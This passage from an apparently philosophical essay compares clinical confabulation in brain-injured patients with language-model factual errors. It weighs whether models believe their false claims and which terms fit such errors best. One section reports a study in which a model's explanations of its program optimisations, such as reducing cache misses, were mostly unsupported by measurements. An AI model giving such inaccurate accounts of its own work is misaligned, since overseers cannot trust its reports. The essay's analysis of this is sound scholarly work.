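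The best evidence of sincerity is that some patients act on what they say. Besides the retired psychiatrist who kept leaving to see patients, Schnider describes a young lawyer with inflammation of the brain who searched desperately for her files, convinced she was due in court. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* mentions patients who set off by train for jobs they had held when young. In *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues (2017) studied 20 patients in Granada. Those who could walk tried to leave or go to work. Those with conditions such as paralysis of one side tried to walk anyway, and staff had to restrain them to stop them falling. Someone pretending to be healthy would have little reason to risk a fall.

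Patients also hold to their claims when the facts are in front of them. Bortolotti retells the case of a woman whose left arm was paralysed after a stroke. When her doctor asked whether she was clapping, she said she was, although her left arm did not move.

Clinicians treat this resistance to good evidence as a sign of conviction, but it can also count against belief. A patient's resistance shows that she is not just telling the doctor what he wants to hear, but also that something has gone wrong with the way she forms beliefs. In a model, resistance can likewise rule out deference to the user without showing that the model believes its claim.

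When researchers ask patients to rate their confidence, the results vary more than Hirstein's phrase "serene and complete certainty" suggests. *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* describes a study in which people with Korsakoff's syndrome were worse than other people with amnesia at judging what they knew but could not recall, although the two groups had equally good recognition memory. In *Explicit and implicit monitoring in neurodegeneration and stroke*, people with Alzheimer's disease were overconfident but people with frontal brain disorders were not, even though clinicians often link confabulation to frontal damage.

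*Increased memory confidence and delusions in Alzheimer's disease* found that patients with delusions were more confident in their memories than those without, although the difference was statistically significant only for correct answers. It also notes that some researchers ask for a yes-or-no judgement of confidence, while others measure how long someone presses a button. None of these studies selected patients because they confabulated, so we cannot learn from them how certain confabulators are. They do show that measuring confidence is a problem in people as well as in models.

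### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

In 1987, Michael Kopelman distinguished two types of confabulation. Provoked confabulations are wrong answers to questions that test memory, and he regarded them as a normal response to a faulty memory. Spontaneous confabulations are more sustained and elaborate, and they come up in ordinary conversation. Kopelman attributed them to frontal damage on top of amnesia, which causes patients to retrieve memories incoherently and out of context.

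Some confabulations fit neither type, as *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* points out. Schnider distinguishes four:

- **simple provoked confabulations**, such as "remembering" a word that was not on the list in a memory test;
- **momentary confabulations**, which are false statements in conversation or in reply to a question;
- **fantastic confabulations**, which are wholly implausible;
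- **behaviourally spontaneous confabulations**, on which the patient acts.

The psychiatrist and the lawyer belong to the last group, where the evidence of belief is strongest. A false birthday from a chatbot is more like a momentary confabulation, the kind clinicians report most often. Relatively few patients who produce momentary confabulations confuse the past with the present as the psychiatrist did. Comparing the chatbot with her may therefore overstate how far it resembles human patients in believing what it says.

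Patients also vary in how consistent they are. Bortolotti cites a woman who said in one conversation both that her husband had died four years earlier and been cremated, and that he was a patient on her ward. *Confabulation*, an overview from cognitive neuroscience, reports that some patients' stories are bizarre or contradict themselves, but just as many are coherent and fairly ordinary. The tendency to confabulate can last longer than any one story. In *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, a patient called AB confabulated for several weeks about her own life and about general knowledge.

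Confabulators also sometimes give no answer when their memory fails. Triviño and colleagues tested their patients' recall of words, pictures, news items and personal events, and allowed them not to answer. Before treatment, the ten patients in one group averaged 30.0 confabulations, 22.0 correct answers and 26.3 non-responses.

A test that required the same answer eight times out of ten would therefore probably exclude some people whom clinicians regard as confabulating. This is a problem for using consistency as a substitute for belief. It also means that giving three different dates does not by itself make DeepSeek-V3's case different from every human one. But a clinician can still assume that a patient who changes her story believes each version as she tells it, and it is much less clear that we can assume this of a model.

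### The parity argument

Some models state a falsehood without hedging, use it in their work and defend it when challenged. Clinicians attribute false beliefs to patients who behave this way, so by the same reasoning we should attribute them to the models too.

The comparison is difficult because clinicians already know that people have beliefs. The lawyer presumably kept most of her beliefs when she fell ill, so her behaviour only has to show whether she believes she is due in court. It is disputed whether models have any beliefs, and a system that had merely learned to write as believers do might behave in the same way.

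Suppose, for example, that there is a 50 percent chance that a patient believes a claim, and that she would act in a certain way 90 percent of the time if she believed it and 10 percent of the time if she did not. Seeing her act that way raises the probability that she believes it from 50 to 90 percent.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model believes the claim, a 10 percent chance that it has beliefs but not this one, and an 80 percent chance that it has no beliefs and only imitates a believer. If imitation would also produce the behaviour 90 percent of the time, the same observation raises the probability that the model believes the claim only from 10 to 11 percent.

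A defender of parity can reply that the 80 percent is a prejudice. We don't make a stranger prove that she has beliefs before we ask what they are. If we accept a confused and inconsistent patient as a believer but require a model to be coherent and stable, we may be favouring our own species.

This reply is partly right. It would be biased to expect more consistency from a model than from a patient, or to treat errors that people also make as proof that a model believes nothing. But models learn from text that people with beliefs wrote, which is a specific reason to worry about imitation. We would have the same worry about a woman searching for court files if we knew she was an actor.

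Researchers can also address the worry by choosing tests that imitation is less likely to pass. If imitation would produce the behaviour only 10 percent of the time, the probability of belief in the example rises to 50 percent. Smolin and Wilder studied medical decisions that could be predicted from a single number, and these come closer to such a test than a repeated answer does.

Applying the same standard to people and models does not always favour attributing belief. Delusions overlap with confabulations, and Bortolotti reports that philosophers disagree about whether delusions are beliefs. Some regard them as acts of imagination, and others as acceptances, as when a lawyer accepts her client's innocence without believing in it.

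One reason to doubt that a patient believes what he claims is "double bookkeeping", in which his conduct does not fit the claim. A man may say that the hospital staff want to poison him and then eat the food they bring. If that is a reason to doubt that he believes his claim, it is also a reason to doubt that a model believes a claim that affects only its answers to direct questions.

### Positive, negative and neutral analogies

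The parity argument compares patients and models as wholes, but they may be alike in some ways and different in others. In the 1960s, the philosopher Mary Hesse divided analogies into three parts. The positive analogy is the set of features that two things share, the negative analogy is the set known to differ, and the neutral analogy is the set that might or might not be shared. When physicists compared gas molecules to billiard balls, motion and collision belonged to the positive analogy and colour to the negative. They could use the neutral analogy to decide what to investigate next.

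The table applies Hesse's terms to Hirstein's six conditions.

| Condition | Patients | Models | Analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims that p | Speak, draw or point | Produce text that can serve as a claim | Mostly positive |
| Believes that p | Often act on it | Sometimes use it in other tasks, sometimes give a new answer each time | Neutral; negative for random guesses |
| The thought is ill-grounded | Damaged memory or perception | Missing or misapplied information | Positive, with different causes |
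| Does not know this | The brain's check fails | Some errors come with an internal warning and others do not | Neutral |
| Should know this | A healthy brain would reject the claim | No healthy state for comparison | Mostly negative |
| Is confident that p | Sound certain, and may act on it | Often write without hedging | Positive for manner, neutral for certainty |

The requirement that the speaker should know better is the hardest to apply to language models. Pantsar and Fabry argue that a chatbot's factual mistakes are not normally bugs, because the software is running as its programmers intended. A system that learns general patterns from text will get some facts wrong even when nothing is broken. We could still say that a model should have declined to answer if its developers had trained it to do so. That standard would come from the model's intended purpose, as it does when we say that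 a smoke alarm should have gone off.

Hesse also held that an analogy supports an inference from one shared feature to another only if those features are causally connected in the familiar case and no known difference affects that connection. A patient sounds certain because she is certain, so her manner is evidence of her state of mind. But training can make a model sound certain whatever its internal state, so its manner is much weaker evidence that it believes what it says.

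### A knowledge fault and a checking fault

Hirstein traces confabulation to two faults, one in memory or perception and one in checking. These faults give us more to compare with language models than the symptoms do. His two-phase theory predicts that someone with only the first fault will admit to having a problem. As predicted, patients whose damage is confined to the hippocampus, which helps form memories, or to other parts of the temporal lobes freely say they cannot remember. Patients whose frontal lobes are also damaged tend to confabulate.

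Hirstein finds the same pattern outside memory. People with Anton's syndrome insist that they can see, although they are at least partly blind. They typically have damage to both the visual areas and the front of the brain. Hirstein also describes patients who have had surgery to disconnect the two hemispheres of the brain. If such a patient closes his eyes and a doctor puts a key in his left hand, only the right hemisphere receives the information, and it cannot speak. The left hemisphere confidently names something else, such as a pen.

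Schnider agrees with Hirstein that a check fails in behaviourally spontaneous confabulation, but disagrees about which one. Hirstein places the failed check among the brain's executive processes, which control and test other mental processes. Schnider found that these patients performed no worse on executive tests than people with equally severe amnesia who did not confabulate. He proposes that the failure is in a faster, unconscious check on whether a memory concerns the present.

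To test this, he showed people a long series of pictures and asked whether each one had appeared earlier in the series. He then repeated the task with the same pictures. Every picture was now familiar, so people had to tell whether they had seen it earlier in that round or only in the first. Confabulating patients increasingly claimed to have already seen pictures that were new to the round, while other people with amnesia did not. In healthy people, the brain responded to such pictures after 200 to 300 milliseconds, before recognition begins.

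A counterpart to the knowledge fault is easy to find in models. A model may be unable to recall a birthday that appears only once in its training data, although in that case it never learned the date rather than losing it. The checking fault has a plausible counterpart in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a tendency to decline was active by default. Claude declined to name a sport for Michael Batkin, much as a patient with only a memory fault admits that he cannot remember. Andrej Karpathy's name weakened this tendency, and Claude credited him with a paper he had not written.

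The parallel with patients is less convincing for other models. Qwen3-1.7B seems to answer by default, so it may have no general check that could fail. The models that Kim and colleagues tested could apparently decline to answer, but rarely did so until they were given permission. This resembles the old idea that patients make things up because they are embarrassed to have no answer. Schnider accepts that explanation for some momentary confabulations, but not for behaviourally spontaneous ones.

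A treatment for patients shows another difference. In nine sessions over three weeks, Triviño and colleagues gave patients short sets of material to remember. They then showed the patients the material again alongside every mistake, and told them that it was better not to answer than to guess. Confabulations fell from an average of 30.0 to 8.1 in the treated group, and rose from 29.9 to 35.5 in the group still waiting for treatment. The study was small and not randomised, and the therapist knew who was in which group. But five patients from the waiting group were treated later, and they improved too.

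The treated patients' correct answers rose from 22.0 to 42.6 while their non-responses fell slightly, so they did not improve by declining more often. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, by contrast, the models' confabulations fell as their expressions of uncertainty rose. The patients had just studied the material, so they could learn to retrieve more of it, but permission to decline does not give a model a fact it lacks. Both results are improvements, but a treatment that works for patients may not suggest a remedy for models.

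### How strong a likeness

Borrill (2026) makes the strongest claim in *The Semantic Arrow of Time, Part IV*, writing that the parallel with Korsakoff patients "is not metaphorical—it is formal". On his account, a language model chooses each token based on the ones before it and cannot take it back, and a patient's brain produces a memory without comparing it with what happened. Neither checks its output against reality, so someone else has to find any mistakes.

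To show that two systems are formally the same, one must define their parts and relations and show that these match. Borrill defines the pattern and lists similarities in a table, but the definition is broad enough to include email and file synchronisation. A cloud service that silently deletes someone's changes and then marks the file as up to date fits the pattern as well as a patient does. Even if fitting the pattern makes two systems formally the same, it does not show that a model has anything like a patient's mind.

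Borrill's table also pairs the patient's belief with the model's fluent and confident output, which assumes that the two correspond, the point in dispute. He names damage to the hippocampus as the root cause of confabulation in patients, but Schnider found that confabulators often have no such damage, and Hirstein describes people with hippocampal damage who readily admit that they cannot remember.

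The account of models has similar problems. A model cannot erase a token it has produced, but it can correct itself afterwards, as a speaker can. Borrill rightly objects that a model also produces each step of its reasoning only forwards, but later steps can still take account of an earlier mistake. And if the architecture were the whole explanation, a change of instructions could hardly have removed most of the confabulations that Kim and colleagues found.

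*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* makes the more modest claim that models may show a "structural analog" of confabulation, and it offers checkable evidence. In one experiment, a model edited computer programs to make them run faster and explained each change. Its changes helped 72 percent of the time, but measurements supported only 41 percent of its explanations. For one program, the model explained its change as a way to reduce cache misses, which occur when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program ran up to about 1 percent faster, but the rate of cache misses hardly changed.

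The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment did something similar when they said they chose their tights for the knit. In both cases, the explanation is plausible but doesn't match the likely cause of the result. This similarity holds whether or not the model believes its explanation.

It is also limited to certain tasks. When the model adjusted the training settings of a neural network, and had more direct information about what was going wrong, measurements supported 90 percent of its explanations, although only 60 percent of its changes helped. The measurements are an imperfect guide to causes, and by the paper's estimate each percentage could be off by 10 to 15 points. Even so, a claim about a particular relation between explanation and cause is far easier to test than Borrill's, because it can fail in one task and hold in another.

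*The Character of Confabulation*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, tries to measure the likeness directly. It takes Kopelman's spontaneous type to be confident, elaborate and coherent, and his provoked type to be a briefer wrong answer to a direct question. It then turns three features into measurements:

- how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, as a measure of how confidently it delivers the answer;
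- how much it elaborates on the answer;
- the gap between its reported and actual confidence, as a measure of failed self-monitoring.

The study applied these measures to 200 answers to factual questions from a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. The resulting labels agreed well with human labels on 50 examples, with a kappa of 0.71. When the model could reason before answering, it attempted every question and got 17 percent right. Another 29 percent of its answers counted as spontaneous confabulations and 37 percent as provoked ones. Without reasoning, it declined 69 percent of the time and got 3 percent right.

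If every answer other than a refusal was an attempt, the model without reasoning was right in about 10 percent of its attempts. Reasoning therefore made each attempt more reliable, but it also led to many more false answers because the model stopped declining to answer.

The clinical labels are harder to justify. Every answer was a reply to a question, so calling some of them spontaneous keeps Kopelman's description of confidence and elaboration but drops the idea that the patient speaks unprompted. The model also had no chance to act on its answers, as Schnider's behaviourally spontaneous type requires. The agreement with human labels shows that a computer can apply the categories much as people do, but not that the categories have the same causes in models as in patients. The same model could switch from declining to confabulating with a change of mode, so the profile describes a model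 in one setting rather than a lasting condition like the patients'.

### The case against the word

Pantsar and Fabry think that people should stop using "confabulation" for chatbot mistakes, even as a metaphor. They draw on George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's theory that a metaphor helps us understand one subject by mapping features of a more familiar one onto it. In their view, such a metaphor can fail in three ways:

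- The two subjects may be too different. "Snakes are just big worms" leaves out the fact that a snake can kill.
- Nobody may know how to map one onto the other, as with "mathematics is poetry".
- The supposedly familiar subject may itself be unclear. "Life is hell" tells us little, because people understand life better than they understand hell.

Pantsar and Fabry argue that "confabulation" fails in the third way because researchers use it for so many conditions, from dementia to healthy people's explanations of their choices. Narrowing it to false memories would make it clearer, but it would then fail in the first way, because chatbots have no personal past to misremember. They add that people confabulate partly to make sense of events that matter to them, and that there is no evidence that chatbots do this.

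The objection about unclear meaning is sound, and a writer can meet it by saying which definition she uses. The objection about personal memory is weaker, because clinicians also count false answers about general knowledge as confabulation. Triviño and colleagues used an interview that asks patients what happened to the Twin Towers, who won the World Cup in 1977 (there was no men's football World Cup that year) and what the invented word "adikapo" means. Researchers could ask a chatbot the same questions. Hirstein's definition does not require a personal past either, since it covers claims about what someone sees or why she acted.

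The objection about purpose depends on clinicians agreeing more than they do. Schnider found no link between the wish to fill gaps and behaviourally spontaneous confabulation. An analogy can also be useful when the things compared differ in some features, as long as nobody draws conclusions from the features they don't share.

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Confabulation* that "confabulation" is a better word than "hallucination" because it does not suggest that a model perceives anything, carries less stigma, and also applies to healthy people, who often fill gaps when they tell a story. They define confabulation as an impulse to turn the available information into a coherent narrative, inventing details if necessary, and this definition does not require belief or certainty.

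To support it, they used a classifier to score how much texts resembled stories, from 0 to 1. In three sets of dialogues, false or unsupported responses scored higher on average than truthful ones. But in the set with one of the clearest differences (0.620 against 0.518), people wrote the original responses. In the only set made up entirely of ChatGPT's false responses and their correct counterparts, the false responses averaged 0.655 and the correct ones 0.638. These results are weak evidence that storytelling explains models' errors.

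"Bullshit", Harry Frankfurt's word for speech that is indifferent to truth, is a rival description. Pantsar and Fabry discuss a 2024 paper by Hicks and colleagues, who distinguish hard bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead people about the speaker's aims, from soft bullshit, which does not. Hicks and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

Pantsar and Fabry reply that even soft bullshit suggests a speaker with an agenda. Hicks and colleagues also argue that ChatGPT could count as a hard bullshitter because we can usefully describe it as intending to deceive. Pantsar and Fabry answer that being able to describe a system this way does not show that it intends to deceive. Appealing to the developers' intentions does not help either, since that changes the subject from the chatbot to its makers, and nobody has shown that the makers set out to deceive users.

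Calling a model's errors "bullshit" rather than "confabulation" also implies a different state of mind, because a confabulator believes what she says, while a bullshitter doesn't care whether it is true. Neither description fits every case. GPT-4o was more likely to abstain when its confidence was low, so it was not wholly indifferent to whether it would be right. But DeepSeek-V3's three dates look more like indifference than belief.

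Pantsar and Fabry prefer to call such output "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" or "wrong". They worry that some people will take psychological words such as "confabulation" literally and, for example, trust a chatbot with their emotional problems because they think it understands them. The plain words avoid this risk but don't distinguish a persistent error from a random guess. A researcher can make that distinction by adding a description, such as "the same wrong date in ten samples", which is longer than "confabulation" but clear to readers.

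### Four ways to describe the errors

The words used to describe an error affect what readers can infer about how to detect and correct it, whether the model was sincere, and whether anyone is to blame. The table lists what follows if each description is accurate.

| Description | Detection | Remedy | Sincerity | Blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal confabulation, meeting Hirstein's conditions | Asking the model if it is sure may not help | Supply the missing knowledge or repair the check | The model believes its claim | The model is not lying; others may still be at fault |
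| Consistent output without hedging | Asking again will rarely expose the error | Outside information may help | Nothing follows | Nothing follows |
| A technical definition without mental conditions | Depends on the definition | Depends on the definition | Nothing follows | Nothing follows |
| "Factually incorrect" | The claim conflicts with the facts | The claim needs correcting | Nothing follows | Nothing follows |

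Using the word "confabulation" literally permits the most inferences and needs the most evidence. Someone who says that a model literally confabulated has to show that it believed the claim, was certain of it and should have known better. Evidence that the model uses a false claim in other tasks and defends it when challenged may meet part of this standard, but a single confident answer does not.

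Behavioural counterparts support a narrower conclusion that is often enough for an engineer. If a model gives the same wrong answer to many wordings of a question, she can expect that sampling it again will not reveal the error and that she will need another source to check the answer, though she cannot conclude that the model was honest.

Technical definitions can support more specific predictions, but the predictions depend on the definition. If an error is a confabulation in Farquhar and colleagues' sense, further samples should reveal it because the answers will vary. If it is one in Kim and colleagues' sense, varying the question will not produce the right answer, and outside information is more likely to help. An engineer who confuses the two could choose the wrong methods for detecting and fixing the error. Sui and colleagues' definition would help with neither task unless a text's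 resemblance to a story turned out to be a good sign of error.

"Factually incorrect" is the safest description when nobody has investigated the cause. It describes the result without suggesting that a particular test will detect similar errors. "Bullshit" implies that the model is indifferent to truth. If that were accurate, developers might try to make the model more sensitive to truth, and users would have reason to deny that it was sincere, but they would first need evidence of this.

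None of these descriptions determines who is responsible for the harm an error causes. We do not blame a confabulating patient for lying, but we would blame a hospital that asked him for another patient's medication dose and used his answer without checking it. Likewise, a developer who rewards guessing, or a company that publishes a model's answers unchecked, may be at fault even if the model believed those answers. Pantsar and Fabry suspect that AI companies like the word "hallucination" partly because it disguises a weakness in their products. "Confabulation" could disguise it too if the word led people to treat a foreseeable error as an honest mistake.
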